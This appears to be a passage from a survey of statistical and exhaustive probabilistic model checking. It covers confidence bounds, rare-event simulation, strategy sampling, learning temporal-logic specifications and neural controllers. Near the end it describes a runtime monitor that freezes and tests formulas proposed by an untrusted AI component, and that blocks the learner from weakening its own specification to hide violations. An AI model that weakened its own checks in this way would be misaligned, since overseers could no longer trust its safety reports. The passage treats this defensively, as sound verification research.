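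To get a lower bound on the average, the analyst replaces the highest 4.3% of the results with the lowest possible reward. For an upper bound, the analyst replaces the lowest 4.3% with the highest possible reward. Suppose rewards can range from 0 to 100 and all 1,000 runs earn exactly 2. The DKW interval for the average is 1.9 to 6.2, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0 to 6.3. The upper bounds are similar because both account for possible unseen rewards of 100, but DKW gives a much tighter lower bound.

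The lower bound does not require a maximum reward, so it also works without a step limit. With enough runs, it gets as close to the true average as the user likes, although the user can never tell how close it is.

Budde and colleagues tested these methods on 44 benchmark instances. They added step limits where necessary, chosen by experiment so that the average stayed the same to three significant digits. For methods with a fixed number of runs, they used 1,000 runs per analysis and repeated each analysis 5,000 times, at a nominal confidence of 95%:

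| Method | Instances with coverage significantly below 95% | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval | 10 | 90.8% |
| Student's t, a variant for small samples | 9 | 90.2% |
| Textbook interval, stopping when narrow enough | 16 | 72.3% |
| Hoeffding | 0 | 100% |
| DKW | 0 | 99.9% |

With a fixed number of runs, the textbook interval did reasonably well, averaging 94.6% coverage. A user whose system resembles these benchmarks would lose little by using it, but users can't tell from its output when their system is more like the one with 39% coverage. Stopping early gave clearly worse coverage.

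The sound methods' coverage of nearly 100% indicates that they are very conservative, and as a result they take a lot of computation. When the user set the permitted error instead of the number of runs, Hoeffding's inequality needed so many runs that 39 of the 44 instances took more than ten minutes. With 500,000 runs, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals. Without a step limit, every tenfold increase in runs reduced the gap between the lower bound and the true average by a factor of about 2.6.

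Because the DKW inequality covers the whole distribution, the same runs can answer other questions without using up more of the permitted error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues added support for some of these questions to version 3.1.287 of modes in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025). One of them is about the quantile, the smallest value that a given share of runs does not exceed. The quantile can have a finite upper bound even when the average does not, because a few very large rewards barely affect it.

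They tried this on a coupon collector model with 17 billion states. After 1,000 runs, modes could give only a lower bound of 11.82 on the average number of draws, but it placed the 30% quantile between 10 and 11. More runs do not always narrow such a range to a single value. If a reward is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the median is 1 by this definition, but it would be 2 if the reward were 1 with a probability even slightly below one half, and no sample can rule that out.

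## Large systems, rare failures and unresolved choices

Sampling can handle models that are too large for an exhaustive tool to store, such as the coupon collector with its 17 billion states. But it has more difficulty than exhaustive computation when failures are so rare that a sample of practical size is unlikely to contain one, or when a model contains choices without assigned probabilities.

### A direct comparison on growing models

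Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran both methods on the same models and computer in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*. Younes had helped develop the sampling method, and the other three authors develop PRISM. The study appeared at a conference in 2004 and later as a longer journal article.

Each property had a deadline and a probability threshold. One model was a network of two queues in series, and the question was whether the chance of both filling up before the deadline was below 50%. In another, a server visits a ring of stations in turn, and the question was whether it had at least a 50% chance of returning to a station with a waiting message before the deadline. Each extra station more than doubles the number of states.

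The computer was a 500 MHz PC with a limit of 700 MB per process. The exhaustive method stored the transitions compactly but needed three eight-byte numbers per state, which limited it to 31 million states in theory and about 27 million in practice. Sampling never ran out of memory, and the charts for the ring of stations extend to about 10^14 states.

For both methods, running time is proportional to the deadline and to the highest rate at which the system changes state. It is also proportional to the number of transitions in the model for the exhaustive method, and to the number of runs for sampling. As a rough guide, sampling is therefore faster when the test needs fewer runs than the model has transitions.

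Wald's sequential test needs the most runs when the true probability is near the threshold. Younes and colleagues used it with an indifference region from 49.5% to 50.5%. With an error rate of 1%, their formulas give about 230 runs if every run satisfies the property, but about 53,000 on average if the true probability is 50%. Lowering the error rate to one in 100 million multiplies the number of runs by 4 in the first case and by 16 in the second.

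They also measured how accuracy affects running time on a ring of ten stations, which has about 15,000 states. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubled the sampling time, and making the indifference region 100 times narrower increased it a hundredfold. Greater precision adds almost no time to the exhaustive method. With an error rate of 0.01%, the two methods took equally long when the region extended about 0.00007 on each side of the threshold. With a wider region, sampling was faster even on this small model.

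Long deadlines can favour the exhaustive method. In the queueing network, the program stopped once it detected that the probabilities had settled, so later deadlines took no extra time, while the simulated runs kept getting longer. In the ring of stations, however, a simulated run could stop as soon as the server returned, so the average run length levelled off.

In the 2004 version, Younes and colleagues concluded that engineers could turn to sampling first while still designing a system, not only when memory runs out. They also combined sampling with the exhaustive method to check nested formulas. In their example, a robot has to cross a grid in time while always keeping at least a 50% chance of contacting its base soon. The exhaustive method finds the states where the contact condition holds, and sampling then checks the crossing. On larger grids, this was faster than using the exhaustive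 method for both parts, but the exhaustive step still requires a model that fits in memory.

### The QComp competitions

QComp is a series of friendly competitions between tools for probabilistic models. The first, in 2019, required a relative error of at most 0.1%, which no sampling tool can guarantee every time. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, report on the 2020 edition, which had separate tracks for different kinds of answer:

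- exact fractions
- answers correct up to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic
- answers with a relative error of at most one millionth, every time
- answers with a relative error of at most 5%, with 95% probability
- answers with a relative error of at most 0.1%, from methods that need not guarantee it, with a variant that gave each tool ten minutes to get as close as it could

Nine tools took part, on 100 combinations of model and property, with a limit of 30 minutes for each in the main tracks. The sampling tool modes entered the 5% and 0.1% tracks, but only for Markov chains. The table shows how many Markov chain problems the general-purpose tools solved correctly:

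| Tool | Method | Solved at 5% error | Solved at 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| modes | sampling | 27 | 19 |
| Storm, automatic settings | exhaustive | 32 | 33 |
| Storm, fixed settings | exhaustive | 25 | 26 |
| PRISM | exhaustive | 22 | 24 |
| mcsta | exhaustive | 17 | 15 |

With an allowed error of 5%, modes solved more than 20 of the problems in a few seconds each. Excluding Storm with automatic settings, it was fastest on 24 of the 32 problems it could attempt. At 0.1%, it was fastest on only eight. Sampling needs about 2,500 times as many runs to reduce the error by a factor of 50. The exhaustive tools could also use plain value iteration in the 0.1% track, which required no guarantee.

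Exhaustive tools found exact answers to almost all of these problems within ten minutes, so the competition is weak evidence about models too large for such tools. PRISM's totals are lower partly because it could read only models in its own language.

The 2023 edition of QComp turned to more advanced problems, such as games and models with hidden states, for which few tools exist. A separate competition covers systems with continuous quantities such as position and temperature. *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models* (Abate, 2025) reports the competition's latest results and identifies these continuous state spaces as the main difference from QComp.

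### How many runs a rare failure takes

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a vehicle's probability of colliding is below one in a million per run. If it were exactly one in a million, the probability of no collisions in n runs would be about e^(−n/1,000,000). This falls to 5% at n = 1,000,000 × ln 20, so the manufacturer needs about 3 million runs without a collision for 95% confidence. At one second per run, that would take about 35 days on one computer.

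Estimating the probability takes far longer. To get within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence, the sample has to contain about 384 collisions. This is because the standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, and 1.96 × √384 is 10% of 384. With one collision per million runs, this takes about 380 million runs, or 12 years at one second each. Budde and colleagues give the example of estimating a probability of around 10^−9 with an error of 10^−10, which would take about 380 billion runs.

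Exhaustive computation doesn't have this problem. Suppose a better detector reduces the miss rate to 0.001 at "approach" and the chance of a collision from "late" to 0.001. The same three equations then give a collision probability of about 1.05 in a million. The user has to set a relative tolerance, because an absolute tolerance of one millionth would also allow an answer of almost 0.

Learning a model helps only if the data contain every step that leads to the failure. In 100,000 recorded drives with the better detector, about 105 vehicles would reach "late", and there is a 90% chance that none of them would collide. If none did, a chain learned from those drives would give a collision probability of 0, the same estimate as counting collisions.

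### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the failure common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. For the vehicle with the better detector, it could work like this:

1. Change the simulator so that the detector misses with probability 0.5 at "approach" and the vehicle collides with probability 0.5 from "late".
2. Simulate a run. About 26% of runs now end in a collision.
3. If the run has a collision, give it a weight, which is its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the changed one. Otherwise count it as 0.
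4. Repeat, and average the results over all runs.

The trace "approach, late, collided" has a probability of 0.000001 in the original model and 0.25 in the changed one, so its weight is 0.000004. Each trace's weight exactly cancels the factor by which the trace appears too often. With these settings, estimating the collision probability to within 10% takes about 1,200 runs instead of 365 million.

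The analyst needs to know the original probabilities of the changed moves and be able to alter them, so the method does not work on a black box. It also requires a good guess about how the failure happens. Suppose the brakes also fail in one run in a million, causing a collision, and the analyst leaves that probability unchanged. The true collision probability is 2.1 in a million, but 1,200 runs will almost certainly contain no brake failure, so the estimate will be close to 1.05 in a million, with a reported margin of about 10%.

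The average over infinitely many analyses would still be correct, but that is little help to someone who does only one. The average is correct because about one analysis in a thousand would contain a brake failure and give an estimate some 800 times too high.

Importance sampling is easier to automate when the possible causes of failure are listed in advance. DFTRES, one of the QComp tools, uses it on dynamic fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures combine to cause a system failure. In the 5% track, DFTRES solved 10 of the 12 problems it could attempt.

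### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities alone and restarts runs that have come close to failure. The analyst first divides the way to the failure into levels. The five-state model has only one level between the start and a collision, which is "late":

1. Simulate runs from the start until they reach "late" or end. Save the full state of each run that reaches it.
2. Calculate the share that did, which is about 0.00105.
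3. Start many new runs from the saved states and calculate the share that end in a collision, which is about 0.001.
4. Multiply the two shares.

This takes about 1.5 million runs for an error of 10%. More levels greatly reduce the computation needed. If a model also tracked distance and speed, the analyst might find six levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1. About 125,000 short runs would then be enough.

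The method does not require the transition probabilities, but the simulator must be able to save its state mid-run and restart from it. The analyst also needs a measure of how close each state is to failure. The tool modes automates much of this. In QComp 2020, modes did not use the feature, and its running times rose sharply on the rarer events.

Splitting can give a wrong estimate when states at the same level are not equally dangerous. Suppose 1% of entries into "late" happen in fog, where a collision is 100 times as likely. Fog then accounts for about half of all collisions. If the first stage saves 50 states, there is a 60% chance that none is in fog. Every later run then starts in clear weather, and the estimate is about half the true value, however many runs the analyst adds. An error margin that treats the later runs as independent will be too narrow, because they all descend from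 the same 50 saved states.

### What a simulator does with a choice

A simulator has to pick a speed for the version of the vehicle that can approach at normal speed or fast. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues report in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many statistical tools implicitly pick at random, with equal probabilities. The miss rate at "approach" is then 0.2, and the probability of a collision is 0.04/0.952, or 0.0420. After 9,700 runs, the 95% interval would be about 0.038 to 0.046, so the vehicle would seem to meet a 5% limit even though the probability is 0.0630 in the worst case, when it always goes fast. More runs would narrow the interval around 0.0420 and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

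The gap can be much larger. If a failure happens only when an attacker makes the right choice between two options ten times in a row, picking at random makes the failure 1,024 times less likely than in the worst case.

Some tools, including modes by default, reject models with unresolved choices. DFTRES accepts choices only if they do not change the answer, such as the order of two events that do not affect each other. Exhaustive computation finds the worst case directly, and model-based statistical model checking can give upper and lower bounds on it, but both methods store information about individual states.

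### Lightweight strategy sampling

Lightweight strategy sampling tries many strategies without storing any of them as a table. Each strategy is a random number of 32 bits. Whenever a run reaches a state with k available actions, the simulator does the following:

1. It joins the strategy's number to the binary description of the state.
2. It applies a hash function, which turns the result into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
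3. It divides that number by k and uses the remainder to select an action.

A strategy therefore always picks the same action in the same state, and strategies with different numbers make unrelated choices. The tool simulates a batch of runs for each of many strategies and looks for the one with the most failures. For the vehicle, half of the numbers give the strategy "always fast", so ten random strategies have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of these.

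Picking the strategy with the worst simulated results can overstate the risk. Suppose 1,000 strategies all have a true collision probability of 0.042 and the tool simulates each 30 times. There is about a 74% chance that at least one of them shows six or more collisions, a rate of at least 20%. The tool therefore has to divide the permitted error among all the strategies it tests. If it uses early results to discard strategies, it also needs new runs to evaluate the ones that remain.

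With these precautions, the method gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case collision probability. If some sampled strategy has a collision probability of at least 0.06, then so does the worst case, and the vehicle fails a 5% limit. But if every sampled strategy is below 5%, an untried strategy may still be above it. In a model with two actions in each of 100 states and a single worst strategy, the probability that 10,000 samples include that strategy is about 10^−26. Many other strategies may be nearly as bad, but the tool cannot determine whether they exist.

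D'Argenio and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of sampling with constant memory. An upper bound would require knowing how likely a random strategy is to be optimal, which essentially requires solving the original problem. In QComp 2020, modes therefore used strategy sampling only in the ten-minute track, which required no error guarantee. The one-sided bound is more useful when the designer controls the choices, because the designer needs only one good strategy.

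### Several objectives at once

Designers often have to trade one objective against another. For example, going faster saves time but causes more collisions. The best compromises form the Pareto front, the set of strategies for which no other strategy improves one objective without making another worse. D'Argenio and colleagues extended strategy sampling to this problem in the modes tool by estimating all the objectives from the same runs. In finite time, the result is again a one-sided bound. With the stated confidence, every compromise it shows is achievable, but better ones may exist.

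They tested three versions of the method on 40 problems and compared them with exhaustive tools, mainly Storm. Here are some of the results. The last column shows the factor by which the worst point on the sampled front would have to improve to match the true one, so 1 is perfect. The ranges cover different versions and settings:

| Problem | States | Objectives | Exhaustive | Sampling | Factor |
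|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource gathering | 3,460 | 2 | 0.1 s | over 10 min | none |
| Deep-sea treasure | 532,000 | 2 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 2 | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.3–18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 40.6 million | 3 | over 1 h | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Fruit tree | 2.7 billion | 2 | over 1 h | 2.7–11 s | unknown |
| Small fruit tree | 317 | 6 | over 1 h | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |

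Sampling usually gave quick answers on models too large for the exhaustive tools, but the answers were sometimes very poor. The number of states does not predict which method will do badly. With six objectives, a model of only 317 states was too hard for exhaustive analysis. Sampling also failed on a model that an exhaustive tool solved in a tenth of a second.

The most successful version discards weak strategies early and replaces them with new ones. It gave the best result on 28 of the 37 problems that had a single winner, usually when it started with 3,333 strategies and 30 runs for each. Trying more strategies generally improved the results more than measuring each one precisely. On one problem, three repetitions that differed only in their random strategies gave noticeably different fronts. A user with one result therefore can't tell how much a second attempt would improve it.

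The table below compares the three approaches under each condition:

| Condition | Exhaustive computation | Sampling | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large system | Memory usually grows with the number of states; compact storage helps if the model is regular | Stores one state at a time; the cost depends on the number and length of runs | Needs data on every state that matters, and the learned model must be small enough to check |
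| Failure with a probability of about one in a million | Needs no runs, but the tolerance must be relative | About 3 million clean runs for an upper bound and 380 million for an estimate within 10%; far fewer if the analyst can alter or restart the simulator and knows how failures arise | Data must include each step towards the failure, even if no recording contains the whole sequence |
| Unresolved choices | Finds the best and worst cases over all strategies | Tests one strategy at a time; the worst one found shows only that the true worst case is at least as bad | Can bound the worst case from both sides if the data cover every relevant action often enough |

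## Whether the property itself can be learned

All the methods so far start from a formula that somebody wrote, and this is often a weak point. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, point out that writing specifications by hand is slow and error-prone and requires a detailed understanding of the system. According to Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, many systems have only a partial specification or none. A learned formula can fill this gap and can also help explain a component with no readable logic. For example, an engineer who can't interpret the numbers in a neural controller can still read "it always slows down before a junction".

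But a formula fitted to behaviour describes what a system does, which may not be what it should do. If a vehicle brakes too late in every recording, the learned formula will describe late braking, and the vehicle will pass the check. Many methods therefore learn from both good and bad examples, and whoever sorts the examples judges what the system should do.

### The smallest formula that separates good traces from bad

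Suppose an engineer labels the drive "approach, braking, stopped" as good and "approach, late, collided" as bad. Several short formulas are true of the good drive and false of the bad one, including `F stopped`, `X braking` and `F braking`. A second good drive, "approach, late, braking, stopped", rules out `X braking`. A second bad drive, "approach, braking, approach, late, collided", rules out `F braking`, leaving only `F stopped` of the three.

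*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) gives an exact method for finding a smallest formula of this kind without a template from the user. For each formula size, starting from 1, the program writes a set of logical constraints. The unknowns are the operator or proposition at each place in the formula, how the parts connect, and whether each part is true at each step of each trace. The constraints encode what the operators mean and require the whole formula to be true of every good trace and false of every bad one. A SAT solver, a program that solves such constraints, either finds a solution or shows that there is none, in which case the program tries the next size.

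The search always ends if no trace is in both sets, because a long enough formula can list where each good trace differs from each bad one. Such a formula only describes the examples, so it helps little with new traces. Looking for the smallest formula makes this less likely, but doesn't guarantee that the result classifies traces outside the sample correctly.

Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 samples built from common LTL patterns, and it often ran out of time on the larger ones. A faster variant applies the method to small subsets of the traces and joins the resulting formulas with a decision tree. With the best settings, the variant finished all 192 samples, in 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the exact ones, though about 70% were no larger.

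Exact search also requires the formula to fit every label, so one mislabelled drive can force a much longer formula or make the problem too hard to solve. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) instead uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many constraints as it can. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) addresses cases where the trace itself is in doubt, for example because a sensor may have misread a state.

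### Signals, robustness and fitted numbers

Plain LTL can't compare real numbers, such as speeds and distances, with a limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical comparisons and time bounds. For example, `G[0,5] (distance > 2)` means "for the next five seconds, the distance to the obstacle stays above 2 metres."

STL formulas also have a robustness, a number that measures how far a signal is from breaking or meeting the formula. At any moment, the robustness of `distance > 2` is the distance minus 2. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. The robustness of "always `distance > 2`" is therefore 1.5 if the vehicle's smallest distance over the interval is 3.5 metres, and −0.4 if it is 1.6 metres.

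The formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if it is negative. If the robustness is 1.5 metres, the formula is also true of any signal that always differs from this one by less than 1.5 metres. A distance sensor with an error of at most 1 metre therefore can't have turned a violation into a pass.

The simplest way to learn an STL formula is to fit the numbers in a template such as `G[0,5] (distance > p)`. Suppose the closest distances in three recorded drives were 3.5, 2.8 and 4.1 metres. The formula is true of all three for any p below 2.8. Raising p can only make the formula harder to satisfy, so a program can find this limit by repeatedly halving the range of candidate values. A p of 0 would also fit but would allow almost anything, so some methods look for a tight fit, here just below 2.8.

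The 2.8 metres is only the closest the vehicle happened to come, and nobody has shown that this distance is safe. The next drive may come even closer. If the drives are independent and identically distributed, the three recorded drives and the next one are equally likely to be the closest, so the next one breaks the tight limit with probability 1/4. After 99 recorded drives the probability is still 1/100, even though the formula is true of every one of them.

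With a simulator, a program can look for violations instead of waiting for them. It searches for the inputs that make the robustness as low as possible. If it finds a violation, it adds that run to the data and fits the formula again. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues describe tools that repeat this until the search finds no more violations, though it may have missed some.

### Learning from noisy recordings

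Bartocci, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2014), in *Data-Driven Statistical Learning of Temporal Logic Properties*, dealt with noise by fitting a stochastic model to the data before looking for formulas about the model. In one example, they used recordings of irregular heart rhythms that list each heartbeat's duration and whether it was normal or premature. They fitted a hidden Markov model to each rhythm. This is a Markov chain whose states are not visible and which produces the observed beats at random.

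They then used statistical model checking to estimate how likely each candidate formula was to hold under the models of the irregular and normal rhythms. The score was the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Their earlier paper, *Learning Temporal Logical Properties Discriminating ECG models of Cardiac Arrhytmias* (2013), explains that they started the counts of successes and failures at one to prevent a formula that never held in the simulations from getting an infinite score. An optimisation algorithm tuned the time limits in each formula.

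In trigeminy, a heart rhythm, a pattern of one premature beat followed by two normal ones repeats. The best formula required this pattern to last about 4.25 seconds. The formula had a probability of 0.997 under the trigeminy model and 0.004 under the normal one. But on further recordings from the same database, it was true of 92% of those with trigeminy and 29% of the normal ones. In patients with slow heart rates, a single harmless premature beat with two normal beats on each side could fill 4.25 seconds and so satisfy the formula.

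The trigeminy model came from only three recordings of one patient. Simulation can produce any number of runs from it, but can't add the slow heart rates missing from the recordings. When Bartocci, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti raised the limit to 7 seconds, the share of normal recordings that matched fell to 1.4%, while the share of trigeminy recordings that matched barely changed. But they had seen the errors on these recordings before making the change, so the 1.4% doesn't come from an independent test.

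### Formulas for random systems

Labelled traces are not enough when the systems are random. The vehicle collides with probability 0.021 at normal speed and 0.063 when going fast, but it can produce the same traces at both speeds, and only their probabilities differ. If "approach, late, collided" occurs in a recording at each speed, the same trace is labelled both good and bad, and no LTL formula can separate the two sets.

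Roy and colleagues therefore use whole Markov chains as examples. Their tool, PriTL, receives a set of good chains and a set of bad ones, and looks for a short formula that is true of all the good chains and none of the bad. The formulas put a threshold on the probability of an LTL formula, as in `P>0.9 [ F stopped ]`, and can be joined with "and" and "or". The search has three parts:

1. **Enumeration.** The tool builds LTL formulas in order of size by adding operators to smaller ones. It drops formulas that duplicate others, such as `F F stopped`, which means the same as `F stopped`, and limits how deeply temporal operators can be nested.
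2. **Threshold search.** PRISM computes the probability of each formula in every chain. If the lowest probability among the good chains exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than a set tolerance, the tool returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two.
3. **Boolean combination.** If no single formula works, the tool gives each remaining one the threshold that classifies the most chains correctly. It then tries joining the best of these with the others.

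The tool also discards any formula that has probability 0 in every state of the good chains, or probability 1 in every state of the bad ones, because such a formula can't be a useful part of a larger one.

Roy and colleagues proved that any formula the tool returns classifies all the given chains correctly. They also proved that the tool will return a smallest solution if a single threshold formula within the limits on size, nesting and tolerance can classify them all correctly. The second guarantee does not cover combinations of threshold formulas, because the tool tries only some of them. Neither guarantee covers chains outside the sample.

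The tolerance can hide differences that matter for safety. If the good chain is the vehicle at normal speed and the bad chain is the fast vehicle, `G not collided` has probability 0.979 in the good chain and 0.937 in the bad one. The gap of 0.042 is below the tolerance of 0.05 that Roy and colleagues chose, so the tool would not return this formula. It would return `P>0.79 [ G not late ]`, because the probability of never being late is 0.895 in the good chain and 0.689 in the bad one. This formula helps to explain why the fast vehicle is worse, but it doesn't limit collisions. The tolerance would also hide the difference between collision rates of one in a million and one in a hundred.

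### The frozen lake and the secret-sharing protocol

In the main experiment, agents trained by reinforcement learning crossed a slippery grid of 8 by 8 squares with two campsites, a and b, and several holes. An agent moved in the direction it chose only a third of the time, and otherwise slid sideways. For each task, Roy and colleagues trained ten good agents on the full task and ten bad ones on an incomplete version, then turned each agent's strategy into a Markov chain:

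| Task of the good agents | Task of the bad agents | Learned formula | LTL formulas checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a | `P>0.76 [ G not hole ]` | 24 of 24 | 1.8 s |
| reach a, avoid holes | only one of these | `P>0.76 [ (not hole) U a ]` | 110 of 186 | 3.4 s |
| reach a and stay there, avoid holes | reach a, avoid holes | `P>0.49 [ F G a ]` or `P>0.49 [ G F a ]` | 112 of 186 | 4.9 s |
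| keep leaving a and returning, avoid holes | reach a and stay there, avoid holes | `P>0.5 [ G F not a ]` | 50 of 186 | 3.9 s |
| reach both a and b, avoid holes | reach only one, avoid holes | `P>0.5 [ F a ]` and `P>0.99 [ F b ]` | 476 of 7,314 | 24.1 s |

The tool found short, readable formulas within seconds, and in the hardest task it had to check only 7% of the possible formulas. It spent nearly all of that time computing probabilities with PRISM.

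The formulas are good explanations of how the two groups differ, but they would be poor requirements. The last three don't mention holes, because the bad agents in those tasks avoided holes as well. The 0.76 in the first is also far too lenient, since an agent that fell into a hole on one trip in five would satisfy the formula. Roy and colleagues used only agents that achieved their task with probability above 0.99, so the threshold reflects how often the most careful of the bad agents avoided the holes, a little over half the time.

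The result also depended on the number of examples. In another test, the good agents had learned to visit a and then b, and the bad ones did this less reliably. With ten chains, the tool returned only a condition on reaching b. With more chains, it added a condition on reaching a, but the formula still didn't specify the order of the visits.

The second experiment compared two versions of a protocol in which two parties, A and B, exchange secrets bit by bit. The versions differ only in the order of the bits. With up to five pairs of secrets per party, the tool found in under two seconds that B is more likely to learn one of A's pairs first in one version than in the other. The thresholds rose from 0.88 to 0.97 as the number of pairs increased.

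With six or seven pairs, it found no formula. Roy and colleagues conclude that no single threshold formula within their limits separates the versions. The two versions could still differ. A threshold of 0.97 lies halfway between the two probabilities, and neither can exceed 1, so the gap was already at most about 0.06. With more pairs, the gap may have fallen below the tolerance of 0.05.

Roy and colleagues believe nobody had studied exact learning for this logic before. Related work on other formulas includes *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (2022) and *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025), which uses PCTL.

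### Formulas that fit by chance

A search through thousands of formulas will often find one that fits the data by luck. Suppose someone labels ten drives good or bad by tossing a coin. A formula that is true of a random half of all drives matches all ten labels with probability 1/1,024. Among 7,314 unrelated formulas of this kind, about seven would match perfectly, and all of them would be useless on new drives.

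Choosing a formula using the same runs that are used to check it can invalidate a statistical check. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate formulas, each with a true probability of 0.9, and the analyst has 50 runs. About five of the candidates will be true of all 50. If the analyst picks one of these and calculates a 95% lower confidence limit from the same runs, the limit will be 0.94, which is above the true probability. The calculation would have been valid for a formula chosen before the runs.

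The simplest remedy is to test the chosen formula on fresh runs. A formula that holds with probability 0.9 will hold on all of 50 new runs only 0.5% of the time, no matter how many candidates the search tried. An analyst who has only old recordings can set some aside before the search begins. But if the formula fails and the analyst searches for another, those test runs are no longer fresh.

The alternative is to keep the data and divide the permitted error among the candidates, as in strategy sampling, which corrects the confidence level. With 1,000 candidates, a permitted error of 5% becomes 0.005% for each. After 50 successes in 50 runs, the lower limit is 0.82 instead of 0.94, which is consistent with the true value. Showing a probability of at least 0.94 takes 161 successes in a row with the correction and 49 without it, a modest increase for 1,000 candidates.

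The count has to include every formula the search could have returned. If PriTL's last frozen-lake search had used sampled runs, the count would be at least 7,314 rather than 476, because the tool used the data to decide which formulas to skip.

When the property contains a number fitted to data, there are infinitely many candidates, so this division does not work. The DKW inequality works for a template such as `G[0,5] (distance > p)` because its margin holds for every p at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

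Fresh data do not help if the score is misleading. In city traffic, a vehicle may stop so often that "after every radio message, the vehicle stops within a minute" is nearly always true. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) notes that common scores for learned rules can be high even when events merely occur together and have no real connection. It uses a shuffle test, which destroys one kind of structure in the data and keeps the rest. If the rule about radio messages scores just as well after the message times are shuffled, its score is not evidence that the messages are connected to the stops.

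### Checking a learned formula

A learned formula can be model checked like any other. To check a new frozen-lake agent, an engineer can give PRISM the agent's Markov chain and the query `P=? [ G not hole ]`, or simulate new runs and count those without a fall. The exhaustive computation has no sampling error, so using the agent's chain to learn the formula doesn't affect this agent's result. Showing that the formula separates good agents from bad in general would still require testing it on new agents. If the chain was itself learned from the recordings used to learn the formula, checking the formula on that chain uses the same data twice.

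*From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) combines learning with a statistical check. It sets data aside to calibrate a method that returns a set of STL formulas. It uses part of these data to find promising settings and the rest to test them, and limits the chance that even one unreliable setting passes. If none passes, the method returns the full set of candidate formulas, which is safe but not very informative.

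*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) considers a monitor whose formula must change while the system runs. The formulas have the form "after A, B follows within a given time, with at least a given probability". An AI component may propose a new formula based on everything seen so far. The monitor then freezes the proposal and tests it only on later events, so the test data were never used to form the proposal and the AI component need not be trustworthy.

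The monitor checks after every new outcome whether it has enough evidence, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. Lanotte therefore divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes. A sample of q outcomes gets 6δ/(π²q²), and these amounts add up to δ. A further error allowance covers all the changes over the monitor's lifetime.

This protection requires many more outcomes. In Lanotte's example, showing a probability of at least 0.9 with a permitted error of 1.25% takes 928 outcomes without a failure. An analyst who fixed the number of outcomes in advance and knew that they were independent would need 42. Part of the difference comes from the Hoeffding bound, which Lanotte chose for its short proof. The bound is loose, but it holds even when the outcomes are not independent. In a simulation with a true probability of 0.98, the bound typically required 1,461 outcomes,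 whereas an exact test that assumes independence required 240 with the same division of the error.

A good average can also hide a dangerous failure. If 1% of obstacles are pedestrians, a vehicle that brakes in time for everything except pedestrians still satisfies "after an obstacle appears, the vehicle brakes in time" 99% of the time. Lanotte therefore requires a separate test for cases the designer has marked as protected. If these make up 1% of the total, collecting 928 of them takes about 92,800 outcomes.

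Even then, the guarantee covers only the outcomes in the test, and applies to later ones only if conditions stay the same. Lanotte's experiments used synthetic data. The method also guards against a learner removing violations by weakening its own specification. No revision can drop a protected case or a protected part of the required response, or move the time limits and probability outside a range set in advance. The designer still has to write all of these constraints by hand.

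## Systems with neural controllers and perception

The five-state chain reduces the vehicle's detector to two miss rates. Checking the real network requires connecting it to a description of the world. The network picks an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Exhaustive tools and sampling tools can both analyse this loop. Both produce a probability for the network in the described world, which applies to a deployed vehicle only if the description is accurate.

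### From a network to a finite model

A controller that reads positions and speeds has infinitely many possible inputs, so a model checker can't list every state. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) describes such a system in three parts. The controller is a neural network that always picks the same action in the same state. A known formula gives the next state for every state and action. A fault model gives the probability that an action goes wrong, for example because the brakes don't respond or a command runs twice.

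Only the faults are random, so each step has a few possible outcomes. An analyst can therefore compute the exact probability of failure within a fixed number of steps from a single starting state. Covering a whole region is difficult because it contains infinitely many starting states.

The MOSAIC algorithm groups the states into boxes, each with a range for every variable. Suppose one box contains all distances from 10 to 12 metres, and the network brakes below 11.3 metres but coasts above it. MOSAIC finds this boundary by analysing the network, splits the box there, and builds a Markov decision process with one choice for each part. If the brakes fail 1% of the time, the choice "brake" leads with probability 0.99 to a box containing every state that braking could produce, and with probability 0.01 to a box containing every state that coasting could produce.

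The real vehicle's exact distance determines what the network does. The abstract model leaves out where in the box the vehicle is, and the choice represents this missing information. The maximum failure probability over all strategies is therefore an upper bound for every state in the box. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a cruder version of this method. A network verifier lists every action that the network could output somewhere in a box, and the analysis then allows all of them everywhere in the box.

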